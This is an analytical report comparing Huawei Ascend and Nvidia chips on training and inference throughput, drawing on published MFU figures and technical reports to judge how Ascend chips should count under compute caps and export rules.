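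Such a ratio can also go out of date quickly, as the 950DT shows. According to TecnoAndroid, DeepSeek raised the chip's decode throughput from 2,469 tokens per second per card to about 6,800, while slightly shortening the time per token, by writing new low-level code and spreading the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32. If 6,800 is 30 percent of a GB200's throughput, an equivalence ratio based on the earlier measurement would have rated each card at only about 11 percent of a GB200.

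## How fast do Ascend chips train models compared with Nvidia chips?

Most of the evidence on training concerns the Ascend 910B, whose peak arithmetic rate is about 0.30 of an H100's. In the one study that trained the same small model on both platforms, a 910B seems to have delivered 0.25 to 0.27 of an H100's throughput. For very large MoE models, Huawei's own figures put a 910B at only 0.16 to 0.19 of an H800, though the H800s used a faster number format. That estimate compares similar models from two different companies, because nobody appears to have published the speed of the same large training job on both kinds of chip. For inference, the best evidence suggests that a package of the newer 910C delivers about nine tenths of an H100's performance.

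### Huawei's two large training runs

Huawei's Pangu team described the first run in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). The team pretrained a dense model, which uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 chips. The paper identifies the chips only as Ascend NPUs, but the servers' eight NPUs and 64 GB of memory per NPU fit the 910B.

A model of this size doesn't fit on one chip, so the team split it in several ways at once. Groups of eight chips shared the arithmetic of each layer, and eight such groups formed a pipeline, each holding a different part of the model's 94 layers. This took 64 chips per copy of the model, and 128 copies worked side by side. The later stages of a pipeline have nothing to do until the first pieces of a batch reach them, and the early stages run out of work before the last pieces are through. With p stages and n pieces per batch,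 the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

At the largest batch size, each copy of the model received 16 sequences per step, and chips sat idle for 7 of every 23 time slots, or 30 percent of the time. The team then gave each group of chips six small slices of the model instead of one large one, so that work reached every group sooner. This cut idle time to 6.8 percent and brought MFU to about 43 percent.

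Further software work, such as merging small operations and overlapping communication with arithmetic, raised the MFU again. The paper gives the final figure as "over 50%" in its introduction and over 52 percent in its section on the training system. It also calls the last gain a 9 percent relative improvement, but that would have raised the MFU from 43 percent to only 47 percent, below both reported figures. A rise from 43 to 52 percent is nine percentage points, so the word "relative" is probably a mistake and the final MFU was probably 50 to 52 percent.

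That MFU is high for a cluster of this size. He et al., who studied both H100s and Ascend chips, reached 51.2 percent with a dense 8-billion-parameter model on only eight H100s. If two chips have the same MFU, the ratio of their training speeds equals the ratio of their peak throughputs, which is 0.30 for the 910B3 relative to the H100. This evidence suggests that training large dense models puts Ascend at no disadvantage beyond its lower peak throughput.

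But the paper doesn't state the peak used to calculate its MFU. If the peak was 295 TFLOP/s per chip, 52 percent is 153 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, and the whole run would have taken about 99 days. If it was 400 TFLOP/s, the outside estimate, each chip did 208 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic and the run would have taken about 73 days. The paper also omits the length of the run and the number of tokens per second, either of which would show which peak Huawei used.

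In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), the same team trained an MoE model with 718 billion parameters, of which about 39 billion are active for each token. Before tuning, the training run reached an MFU of 18.9 percent and 0.61 million tokens per second on "4K" NPUs. After tuning, it reached 30.0 percent and 1.46 million tokens per second on "6K" NPUs. These were probably 4,096 and 6,144 chips, because the layout the team describes needs a multiple of 128. The team says its performance simulator modeled the 910B, so the cluster presumably used that chip too.

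Software improvements raised MFU from 18.9 to 30.0 percent on the same type of chip, even though the cluster was larger, which usually makes high utilization harder. The team first saved memory by recomputing some intermediate results and storing others in the host computers' memory, which raised MFU by 15.8 percent over the baseline. Overlapping more of the communication with arithmetic brought the total gain to 28.6 percent. Removing delays in which the NPUs waited for the host processors brought it to 49.2 percent, and merging small operations brought it to 58.7 percent. An Ascend-to-Nvidia training ratio measured before this work would have been too low by more than a third.

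Huawei also designed the model to suit the chip. The team simulated about 10,000 model shapes and chose the one with the best predicted throughput on Ascend. In its simulations, narrower versions of otherwise identical models had about 4 to 25 percent lower throughput. One of these narrower versions had the same width, depth and number of experts as DeepSeek-V3. An operator who uses Ascend to train a model designed for Nvidia hardware might get somewhat lower throughput than Huawei did.

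Low MFU is normal for MoE models, so 30 percent is not as poor as it looks next to 52. He et al. got 23.5 percent from a small MoE model on eight H100s with Nvidia's standard training software, and 27.6 percent after long tuning. The documentation of MindSpeed LLM, Huawei's training software, lists 69.0 percent for the dense Llama-2-7B on 8 NPUs, 44.1 percent for Llama-2-70B on 32, and 31.7 percent for the MoE model Mixtral-8x7B on 64. Both the model and the number of chips differ between these measurements, so the effect of each can't be isolated. The results suggest that Huawei lost little MFU going from 64 chips to about 6,000, provided it calculated both figures the same way.

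### Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek-V3

Of the models trained on Nvidia chips, the closest match to Pangu Ultra MoE is DeepSeek-V3. It has the same architecture and size as R1, the model in Huawei's inference tests. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours, or 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, 2,048 of these GPUs process a trillion tokens in 3.7 days.

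Processing a trillion tokens in 180,000 H800-hours works out to 1,543 tokens per second per H800. Huawei's 1.46 million tokens per second across 6,144 chips works out to 238 per chip. Each Pangu token requires slightly more arithmetic because the model has more active parameters, and the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter corrects for that.

| | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
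| Chips | about 6,144 Ascend NPUs | 2,048 H800s |
| Active parameters | 39 billion | 37 billion |
| Tokens per second, all chips | 1.46 million | 3.16 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | 238 | 1,543 |
| Operations per token (six per parameter) | 234 billion | 222 billion |
| Useful arithmetic per chip | 56 TFLOP/s | 343 TFLOP/s |

By this calculation, a 910B does 0.16 times the work of an H800, or about one sixth.

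Multiplying Huawei's MFU by the chip's peak gives a very different answer. With a peak of 295 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 30.0 percent is 88.5 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, or 0.26 of the H800's 343. With a peak of 400 TFLOP/s, it is 120, or 0.35. The two methods should agree, because MFU is calculated from tokens per second, so at least one of Huawei's inputs must differ from those in the table.

A misprint in the token rate is unlikely. Between the baseline and the final run, MFU rose by a factor of 1.59 and tokens per chip by a factor of 1.60, so the two measures are consistent. The paper also gives a training step time of 17.20 seconds. At 1.46 million tokens per second, each step processes 25.1 million tokens. That is almost exactly 3,072 sequences of 8,192 tokens, a natural batch size for a cluster with 48 copies of the model.

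That leaves the peak and the number of operations per token. If the peak was 295 TFLOP/s, Huawei's figures imply 372 billion operations per token, far more than the 234 billion in the table. For the table's count to be right, the peak would have to be about 185 TFLOP/s, well below the 280 TFLOP/s of the weakest known 910B.

The extra operations most likely come from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in its sequence. The six-per-parameter estimate omits these operations because their number depends on the length of the sequence, not the number of parameters. A language model relates each token only to earlier ones, so it needs just half of all pairs. He and colleagues count that half, while some training software counts every pair.

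According to the paper, Pangu Ultra MoE uses a typical form of DeepSeek's attention design, with 128 heads. With DeepSeek's usual head sizes and sequences of 8,192 tokens, counting attention between every pair of tokens adds about 123 billion operations per token over the forward and backward passes. An extra layer that learns to predict a second token ahead adds about 13 billion more. This brings the total to about 370 billion, within 1 percent of the 372 billion that a 295 TFLOP/s peak implies.

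Huawei therefore probably used a peak of about 295 and counted every pair. A peak of 400 would need 505 billion operations per token, which is hard to reach without also counting recomputation, which MFU normally excludes. By the stricter counting rule that He and colleagues follow, the run's MFU would be about 25 percent instead of 30. This explanation is a reconstruction, because the paper confirms neither the peak nor the counting rule and gives the 8,192-token length only for a smaller test.

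The apparent ratios of 0.26 and 0.35 came from counting operations more generously for Huawei's model than for DeepSeek's. Counting every pair of tokens for DeepSeek-V3 as well, at its pretraining sequence length of 4,096 tokens, gives about 294 billion operations per token, 454 TFLOP/s for the H800, and a ratio of 0.19. Counting only the necessary half of the pairs for both models gives 0.18. Both ratios are slightly higher than the table's 0.16 because they include the extra attention work of Huawei's longer sequences. A 910B therefore did between a sixth and a fifth of an H800's work, and this comparison gives no good support for the figure of one third.

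### Number formats and other differences

Even a fifth is well below the 0.30 expected from the chips' peak 16-bit speeds. One reason is that DeepSeek did most of its matrix arithmetic in FP8, which runs twice as fast as BF16 on an H800. Huawei's team presumably used a 16-bit format, since its chips lack native FP8 support.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the parts of DeepSeek's model that kept their original precision instead of using FP8, because they are sensitive to rounding: the embedding, the output head, the gates that choose experts, normalization and attention. By the stricter count, those parts make up about 16 percent of the model's arithmetic, and the rest could run in FP8. If arithmetic had been the only limit, FP8 would have made the run about 1.7 times as fast as BF16.

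Removing a gain of that size from DeepSeek's figure would raise the ratio from 0.16–0.19 to about 0.28–0.33, in line with the 16-bit peaks. The number format could therefore explain the whole shortfall, but only if DeepSeek got the full benefit of FP8. It almost certainly got less, because FP8 does little to reduce the time that chips spend waiting for each other or on work outside the matrix units. DeepSeek also had to copy partial sums at regular intervals to slower, more precise units to keep errors from building up. The 16-bit ratio for this kind of model is probably between 0.2 and 0.3.

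Which ratio a cap should use depends on the number format developers train in. Developers with H800s can train in FP8, as DeepSeek did, but developers with 910Bs can't. When developers use FP8 on their Nvidia chips, a ratio that assumes BF16 on both sides counts too many H100s for each Ascend chip. That higher ratio is right for developers who prefer BF16 on Nvidia chips for stability.

Huawei also used three times as many chips as DeepSeek, and spreading a job over more chips usually lowers the output of each. Huawei's cluster for the dense Pangu Ultra had 200-gigabit links between servers, half the speed Zuo and colleagues give for DeepSeek's. The 910B might therefore do better in a comparison at equal cluster size.

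Another difference could instead make the ratio too high. DeepSeek's 180,000 GPU-hours are an average over its whole pretraining run, while Huawei's 1.46 million tokens per second matches the timing of a single step. Huawei's average would be lower if its run included slow periods or restarts.

### The same model on both chips

He and colleagues avoided most of these problems by training the same model on both platforms. Their team includes researchers from Tsinghua University and engineers from ModelBest, a Chinese AI company, and none of the listed authors works for Huawei or Nvidia. They wanted to see whether an AI coding agent could write a training program that ran faster than the standard ones. For each combination of model and hardware, the agent started from an empty repository and had to reproduce the standard program's results bit for bit before it could change the calculation to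 make it faster.

One of the models was MiniCPM5-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters. The baseline was Megatron-LM on the H100 and Huawei's MindSpeed on the Ascend chip. All runs in the table used two devices, sequences of 4,096 tokens and batches of 80 sequences. The last two columns give the H100-equivalents per Ascend device, assuming a peak of 989 TFLOP/s for the H100 and two possible peaks for the Ascend device.

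| Software | H100 MFU | Ascend MFU | Ratio if the Ascend peak is 295 | Ratio if it is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.5% | 40.2% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Written by the AI agent | 50.8% | 46.4% | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The paper doesn't state either chip's peak. Its timing and MFU for one attention program imply 989 TFLOP/s for the H100. It gives no such timing for Ascend, but one of the agent's programs is set to use 20 cores, which at 1.8 GHz comes to 295 TFLOP/s, the peak of a 910B3. The lower pair of ratios is therefore more likely. Assuming these peaks, the tuned software processes about 17,200 tokens per second on an Ascend device and 63,300 on an H100.

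Tuning produced a relative gain of 15.5 percent on the Ascend chip, compared with 4.7 percent on the H100. For a model of 130 million parameters on Ascend, the gain was 33.2 percent. Huawei's standard software evidently leaves more of the hardware unused than the H100's does, at least for small models, so how the two chips compare in training depends partly on how much effort an operator puts into the software. AI agents may reduce that effort. On Ascend, the agent needed 3 to 5 rounds of changes to outperform the standard software, compared with 12 to 20 on the H100.

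The Ascend baseline of 40.2 percent is less certain than the tuned result of 46.4 percent. He and colleagues carefully calculated the operations for their own programs, but they could not verify that MindSpeed counts them the same way when it reports its throughput. If MindSpeed uses a coarser count, the baseline could be too high or too low, but the tuned figure would not be affected.

The comparison may also be slightly biased against Ascend. One version of the agent's Ascend software used Muon, an optimizer that does extra matrix arithmetic when it updates the weights, and the H100 software did not. MFU doesn't count that arithmetic, so if the two-device test on Ascend also used Muon, the chip was doing more work than its score shows.

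A two-device test can't show how either chip performs in a large cluster. Each device held a complete copy of the model, so the devices only had to combine their weight corrections, a few gigabytes per step, and never had to exchange the results of individual layers. The links inside a server can move that much data in a small fraction of a second, while a step on Ascend took about 9.5 seconds. The test had no pipeline with idle stages and no experts on distant chips, and a model with 1 billion parameters puts little pressure on memory. A slow or broken chip is also a much rarer problem with two devices than with thousands.

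In the same paper, He and colleagues also trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 32 Ascend devices. MindSpeed's MFU was 33.6 percent, down from 40.2 percent on two devices, while a different version of the agent's software reached 37.0 percent on 32. On H100s, with a model half the size, Megatron-LM's MFU fell from 43.9 percent on two GPUs to 40.3 percent on sixteen. The relative loss was 16 percent for MindSpeed on Ascend and 8 percent for Megatron-LM on Nvidia. This is weak evidence that Ascend loses more efficiency as clusters grow, because the Ascend test went up to twice as many devices and the H100 model differed slightly between the two runs.

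### From the 910B to the 910C

These ratios are for the 910B, while the inference results are for a 910C package, which has about 2.5 times the peak of a 910B3. If a 910C reached the same MFU as a 910B, its training speed would be 0.63 to 0.69 times that of an H100 based on the small-model test, and 0.41 to 0.49 times that of an H800 based on the DeepSeek comparison. Both ranges are below the 0.76 expected from the specifications for arithmetic-limited work, and well below the inference ratio of about 0.9.

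This scaling assumes equal MFU, but the 910C's MFU could be higher or lower. CloudMatrix384 connects its packages through a much better network than the 910B clusters had, which should help with large MoE models. But each die of a 910C has more arithmetic power than a 910B3 and the same memory bandwidth, so it may sit idle more of the time. A measured token rate for a large model on 910Cs, reported with the number of packages and the sequence length, would be much better evidence than this scaling.

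### Models trained wholly on Ascend

Training speed matters for a cap only if developers can finish large runs on Ascend chips, and several say they have. The table lists their claims from 2025 and 2026, along with two small models from He and colleagues.

| Model | Developer | Training on Ascend | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra, 135 billion parameters | Huawei | Pretraining and post-training | Technical paper with MFU |
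| Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion | Huawei | All training stages | Technical paper with MFU and token rate |
| MoE family, 105 billion to over 1 trillion | China Telecom | Whole training process | Technical report on the training system |
| Spark X1, a reasoning model | iFlytek | Whole training process, on Chinese hardware | Company statement |
| GLM-Image, an image generator | Zhipu | Whole training process | Company statement |
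| MiniCPM5-130M | He and colleagues | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Research paper with MFU |
| MiniCPM5-1B | He and colleagues | Last 48,000 steps of pretraining | Research paper with MFU |

The distinction between pretraining and later stages matters because pretraining takes nearly all of the computing time. For DeepSeek-V3, it took 2.664 million of 2.788 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000, or 0.2 percent. Post-training takes more computing time for newer reasoning models, but fine-tuning a model on Ascend still shows little about a company's ability to pretrain one there. MiniCPM5-1B is a borderline case because He and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint that had already been through 480,000 steps. Their run shows that the software works, but not that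 Ascend chips trained the model from the beginning.

Pangu Ultra is the strongest evidence that Ascend chips can train a large model. Pretraining its 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, more than three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 required. The paper reports no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error that can force a team to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Huawei is the only source for this, and it has an interest in showing that its chips work. But the paper describes the model, data schedule and parallel layout in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the numbers are consistent, and they largely are, apart from the error in the relative gain.

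The claims from iFlytek and Zhipu are harder to use because neither came with a token rate or an MFU from which to calculate a training ratio. iFlytek, best known for speech recognition, said in January 2025 that it had trained Spark X1 entirely on Chinese computing hardware, and Huawei is its main partner for such hardware. Zhipu, a leading Chinese model developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image on Ascend servers from start to finish. GLM-Image is also an image generator, so it is weak evidence about training MoE language models, which put far more strain on the network between chips.

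The list is also a biased sample, because companies rarely publish the runs they abandon. It still shows that well-supported teams can complete very large training runs on Ascend chips, which is reason enough for a cap to count these chips as training hardware. Only the two Pangu papers give a utilization figure for a large model, and only one gives the tokens per second needed to check it.

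## Why might Ascend lose more in large-scale training than in inference?

Most of the extra loss in training probably comes from immature software, which teams have improved greatly without changing the chips. Part of it comes from the hardware. Training depends mainly on arithmetic speed, and a 910C package's peak is 0.76 of an H100's. Decode also benefits from the 910C's memory, which is nearly as fast as the H100's. The 910C lacks native support for FP8, a format in which Nvidia's chips can train at up to twice their 16-bit speed. Because each Ascend chip does less work, a large run needs more of them, which makes interruptions more frequent.

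The most detailed evidence is in *SLAI T-Rex*, the July 2026 report on training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 910Cs in Shenzhen. The team post-trained a finished model but updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, so each step included the same forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update as in pretraining. The run had an MFU of 11.67 percent with an open-source training recipe. MFU nearly tripled, to 34.22 percent, on the same kind of chip and network after the team changed how it divided the model, how it used memory, and many of the low-level programs.

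### Waiting for other chips

An inference operator can add capacity with separate groups of chips that don't have to wait for each other. In training, all the chips have to finish a step and combine their corrections to the weights before any can start the next, so one slow chip delays the rest.

In a training profile the Shenzhen team recorded before tuning the system, communication took 40.76 seconds, or 52.2 percent of the time the devices spent running programs.

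| Purpose of the communication | Seconds | Share of communication | Share of device time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining results within layers and across copies of the model (tensor and data parallelism) | 19.71 | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Passing results between groups of layers (pipeline parallelism) | 14.95 | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back (expert parallelism) | 5.91 | 14.5% | 7.6% |
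| Other | 0.18 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Expert traffic, the main communication overhead in MoE inference, took little time here, which the team credits to CloudMatrix384's fast network. Chips spent much of the pipeline time waiting for an earlier group of layers to finish rather than transferring data, partly because the work was unevenly divided. The largest item includes tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's arithmetic across several chips, so they must combine their results within every layer. The first layout had to split layers four ways to fit the model into memory. The team later cut this to two for the attention layers by dividing the experts separately.

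These figures suggest that the problem was mainly the layout of the job, which is a matter of software, although limited memory forced some of the layout choices. Communication was only part of the problem, because removing all of it would have roughly doubled the MFU at most, to about 24 percent, while the tuned system reached 34 percent. Faster computation or less idle time must have contributed another factor of at least 1.4.

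Communication usually takes a larger share of training time as clusters grow, which hurts Ascend more because it needs more chips for the same job. But large Ascend clusters can still reach high utilization. *Pangu Ultra* reports an MFU of over 50 percent for a dense model trained on 8,192 chips.

### Memory

For inference in an 8-bit format, the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up about 1.6 TB, and the KV cache takes up additional memory. For training, the optimizer's data alone takes up 19.2 TB. The chips also have to store intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

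The optimizer's data has been moved to the host computers' memory, and the chips process it in pieces. While a chip updates one piece, it loads the next and sends back the previous one, which hides most of the transfer time. Each die still had 52 to 55 of its 64 GB reserved at the peak. That left too little memory for DualPipeV, a pipeline schedule that overlaps expert traffic with computation but keeps two portions of the model on each device. Not using it probably slowed training only slightly, because expert traffic took so little time.

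The team's profiles also suggest a larger loss of efficiency from recomputation. Several operations ran exactly twice as often in the forward direction as in the backward direction, for example 896 times against 448, probably because the chips were discarding intermediate results to save memory and calculating them again for the backward pass. A complete second forward pass adds a third to the arithmetic of a step, and MFU does not count this extra work.

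It is less clear that memory pressure hurts Ascend more than Nvidia. A 910C package has more than twice as much memory per TFLOP/s of peak throughput as an H100. But the software treats each die as a separate device, so it may have to split a layer that would fit on an H100, and each split adds communication. Memory pressure is a good explanation for why training is harder than inference on any chip, but only a partial one for why Ascend would lose more than Nvidia.

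### The backward pass and other immature code

Inference never runs a backward pass, so engineers' work on serving models doesn't improve the code for it. In the Shenzhen team's profile, the program that used the most computing time was the backward pass of sparse attention, in which the model relates each token to a selected subset of earlier ones. Its share was 16.9 percent, excluding communication.

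The backward step of sparse attention took about 6 times as long as the forward step in one type of layer (24.3 milliseconds compared with 4.17) and about 37 times as long in another (32.9 milliseconds compared with 0.88). A backward pass normally needs only twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

The arithmetic units were mostly idle during this step because the chip was fetching and rearranging scattered data. Some of this work was avoidable, since neighboring tokens selected almost exactly the same data but the program fetched it again for each one. AuraKernel, the team's AI coding agent, rewrote the program to handle several tokens together, which made it 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast. That saved only about 3 percent of all computing time, and the backward step still took more than five times as long as the forward step.

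Part of the remaining slowness may come from the hardware. Ascend's vector units apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, which is harder to do efficiently when the data is scattered. But sparse attention reads memory irregularly on any chip, so we would need to time the same step on an H100 to know how much of the delay is specific to Ascend.

The rest of the code was also inefficient. The profiled step launched 206,503 small programs, called kernels, and about 40,000 of them only converted numbers between formats. Each kernel typically reads its data from memory and writes the result back, so a chain of small operations moves the same data many times. The team replaced seven such chains with combined kernels and saved about 6.7 of 39.8 seconds of computing time. About 4.1 of the 6.7 seconds saved came from forward operations, so the forward pass had immature code as well as the backward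 pass.

Matrix multiplication ran much better. It took a third of computing time, or about 16 percent of all device time, and the multipliers were active for about two thirds of that. They were therefore active for roughly 10 percent of device time, close to the baseline MFU of 11.67 percent. The chips' matrix hardware evidently worked reasonably well when in use, but most of the time it was waiting for data or for other chips.

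### How much software can change the ratio

*TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training on the 910C and the H100. The team, from the same Shenzhen institute and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, used an automatic tool to move existing Nvidia programs to the 910C, then had an AI agent tune them. The agent first studied how Nvidia's software had optimized each program, then looked for the same inefficiencies in the Ascend version.

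The tests covered four models: a small language model, two image classifiers and one that combines images with text. Tuning made the Ascend programs 1.7 times as fast on average. Training on Ascend took 2.8 times as long as on H100s before tuning and 1.5 times as long after, so the training ratio (Ascend's speed divided by the H100's) rose from about 0.36 to 0.67.

Chen and colleagues also used entries from a public contest in which participants train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100s. PyTorch, the most common framework for writing training programs, has a compiler that automatically combines small operations. For one recent entry, this compiler cut the H100s' training time from 338 to 128 seconds. On Ascend, the available compiler couldn't produce a working version of the entry's whole program. The table gives the training ratio for this entry with each combination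 of programs.

| | Ascend, first version (563 s) | Ascend, tuned (257 s) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 without the compiler (338 s) | 0.60 | 1.32 |
| H100 with the compiler (128 s) | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The same chips doing the same job can therefore give a ratio anywhere from 0.23 to 1.32. The fairest figure is 0.50, because it compares two tuned programs. The ratio depends as much on how well the H100 program is written as on how well the Ascend program is. For an early contest entry, which made poorer use of the H100s, the tuned Ascend version reached a ratio of 0.81.

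The tests probably used whole 910C packages, each counted as one chip. Chen and colleagues put the 910C at 76 percent of the H100's peak, which is the figure for a package. A single die would have needed more than twice the H100's utilization to reach that last result of 0.81.

An automatic tool produced the first Ascend versions, and a skilled team would probably have started from something better. The 1.7-fold gain may therefore overstate how much speed experienced Ascend users are missing. The tests also used at most eight devices on each side, so they leave out most of the communication and memory problems in the Shenzhen run. Still, they show that on small jobs, software accounts for much of the gap between the first measured ratio and the 0.76 expected from the specifications.

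### Missing FP8 support

For inference, Huawei got around the 910C's lack of FP8 by converting the trained model to INT8 once. This is harder in training because the weights change at every step, and the corrections to them vary widely in size, a range that floating-point formats handle better than integers. An operator of 910Cs can therefore use the chip's 8-bit speed for inference but will usually have to train in 16-bit formats.

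In training limited by arithmetic, the 910C's speed relative to an H100 falls from 0.76 to 0.38 when the H100 uses FP8. Real runs lose less than this factor of two. For DeepSeek-V3, FP8 could have raised training speed by a factor of 1.7 at most. This disadvantage comes from the hardware, so better code can only partly compensate for it.

The missing format makes no difference when Nvidia's customers don't train in FP8. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes pretraining an MoE model with 501 billion parameters on 6,144 of Nvidia's newer GB300 GPUs. Reflection trained mostly in BF16 and used lower precision for serving. In serving on eight GPUs, FP8 gave 1.5 times as much throughput per GPU as BF16. A comparison with a developer like Reflection should use the 16-bit ratio for training and the 8-bit ratio for inference, which are both 0.76 on paper.

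### Faults and lost progress

MFU normally measures how fast a run goes while it is working, but progress over several weeks also depends on how often the run stops. After a serious fault, the operator has to replace the broken machine, reload the last checkpoint and repeat any work done since. *Beam Model Technical Report* uses "goodput" to mean the share of total time spent on steps that remain in the finished model.

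A fault usually disrupts inference less than training because it affects only part of the service. Reflection could replace failed serving machines while the others kept working, but it had to restart the training job from a checkpoint after a failure in the training system. This advantage is somewhat smaller for large MoE models, because one serving unit can span hundreds of dies.

Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. In the remaining time, the run recovered 103 times, about once every 4.7 hours. The first new step typically came within 10 minutes, but returning to 90 percent of normal speed took about another half hour. Reflection estimates that a typical restart set the run back about an hour in total. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before it had recovered its speed.

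Beam's MFU was 21 percent in steady operation and averaged 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. Goodput was 77 percent, or about 83 percent excluding the 1.7 days spent on other work. With that work excluded, the run averaged about 15 percent of peak, more than a quarter below its steady figure. Better fault detection, more suitable checkpoint intervals and other fixes raised goodput to 92.3 percent for the last fifth of the steps.

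Other Nvidia clusters have had similar trouble. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs. Hardware problems came up almost every week, and a single failed GPU meant restarting the whole job. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from faults during inference, cites a survey of large training runs, which found that 56 percent of the training time for Meta's early model OPT-175B went to dealing with failures.

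According to *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, the average time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs in a job. This puts weaker chips at a disadvantage even if each one is just as reliable, because a job needs more of them. Matching the peak throughput of 6,144 H100s takes about 8,100 packages of the 910C or 20,600 of the 910B3. If those chips failed as often as Beam's GPUs, the 910C run would stop every 3.6 hours and the 910B3 run every 1.4 hours. If each restart took an hour, the 910B3 run would lose most of its time.

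Operators can reduce the damage by restarting faster and saving checkpoints more often. *SPARe* gives a formula for the interval between checkpoints that keeps a system working for the largest share of the time:

T_c = T_s + √(T_s² + 2T_s(T_f + T_r))

T_s is the time to save a checkpoint, T_f the time between failures and T_r the time to restart. If saving takes one minute and restarting takes ten, the best interval between checkpoints is about 25 minutes for a run that fails every 4.7 hours and 15 minutes for one that fails every 1.4 hours.

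Losses on a new platform can also fall quickly. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators of an unnamed new type. Between March and early August 2025, its operators automated fault detection and recovery, and the average recovery time fell from 2.52 hours to 0.16 hours.

*SLAI T-Rex* provides only limited evidence on whether Ascend chips are as reliable as Nvidia's. It reports training the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 800 steps on 128 NPUs without skipped steps or invalid numbers, which shows that the calculations were stable. But the run covered only about 840 million tokens, and the 128 NPUs were probably dies, or 64 packages. At Beam's failure rate, a cluster of 64 chips would go about 19 days between interruptions, so a smooth run of this size is little evidence of how reliable a cluster of thousands would be. A proper comparison would need data from a large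 Ascend run on the number of interruptions, how long restarts took and how training speed recovered.

### DeepSeek's reported failure

In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) quotes the main claims, which the newspaper attributed to three unnamed people: Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend, but the company met "persistent technical issues" in training and switched to Nvidia chips for training, while using Huawei's for inference. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site.

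The evidence is one *Financial Times* report based on three anonymous sources, and accounts in other outlets add little independent support. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) covers the same claims and quotes the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE (2025) credits the detail about Huawei's engineers to Reuters' sources, but The Decoder attributes it to the *Financial Times*, so the Reuters credit is probably a mistake and not a second confirmation.

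The reported division of work fits the other evidence that Ascend does better at inference than at training, but it doesn't show why. "Technical issues" could mean crashes, wrong results or a run too slow to be worth finishing. SiliconANGLE mentions complaints about unstable chips and slow links, and cites Ritwik Gupta, a researcher at Berkeley, on the weakness of Huawei's software. These are general opinions about Ascend and don't explain what went wrong at DeepSeek.

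DeepSeek's later releases don't settle the matter either. A week after the report, it released V3.1, which *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) describes as optimized for Chinese chips. But a model can be optimized to run on a chip without having been trained on it. DeepSeek-V4 ran on Ascend from the day of its release, but that was inference. The Shenzhen team later trained V4-Pro further on 910Cs, but it started from weights DeepSeek had already produced, so its work doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for pretraining.

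If the report is accurate, DeepSeek, a very capable team, could not get a large training run to work on Ascend chips in mid-2025, even with Huawei's help. Huawei had already described two large runs of its own by then, so the chips themselves were capable of it. DeepSeek may have had more trouble because its model or training software was designed for Nvidia hardware.

### Low utilization on Nvidia chips

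Large MoE models also use Nvidia's chips inefficiently. Beam's steady MFU was 21 percent, well below the 34.22 percent in Shenzhen, and it fell to 13.7 and then 7.7 percent in later stages with longer texts. Immature Ascend software also affects inference, as Yu's twelve corrections to the serving software show. Some of the apparent gap between training and inference may come from comparing Huawei's carefully tuned inference tests with less carefully tuned training runs.

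However, MFU is a poor way to compare different chips because a faster chip is harder to use fully. Reflection calculates its figure from a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per GPU, so 21 percent is about 470 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic. If the Shenzhen team used a peak of 752 TFLOP/s per package, its 34.22 percent is about 257 TFLOP/s.

DeepSeek's H800s each did 343 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic when training V3, or 454 if the count includes attention between every pair of tokens. Depending on the count, a 910C package in the Shenzhen system did 0.19 to 0.26 times the work of an H800 before tuning and 0.57 to 0.75 times after. These ratios are rough because the models, cluster sizes and probably the counting rules differ. The H800s also used FP8, which could account for most or all of the gap between the tuned system's ratio and the inference ratio of about 0.9.

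## What do existing chip rules and treaty proposals count?

Most existing rules and proposals count only peak arithmetic, so a 910C package counts as 0.76 of an H100 whatever the job. The best measurements suggest about 0.9 for inference and less for large training runs. The clearest exception is a US export rule from January 2026 that also limits memory bandwidth. But that rule tests each type of chip separately, while a compute cap has to add different types together.

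### Total processing performance

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Published peaks already count both operations, so TPP is the dense peak times the bit length. The H100 has a dense peak of 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

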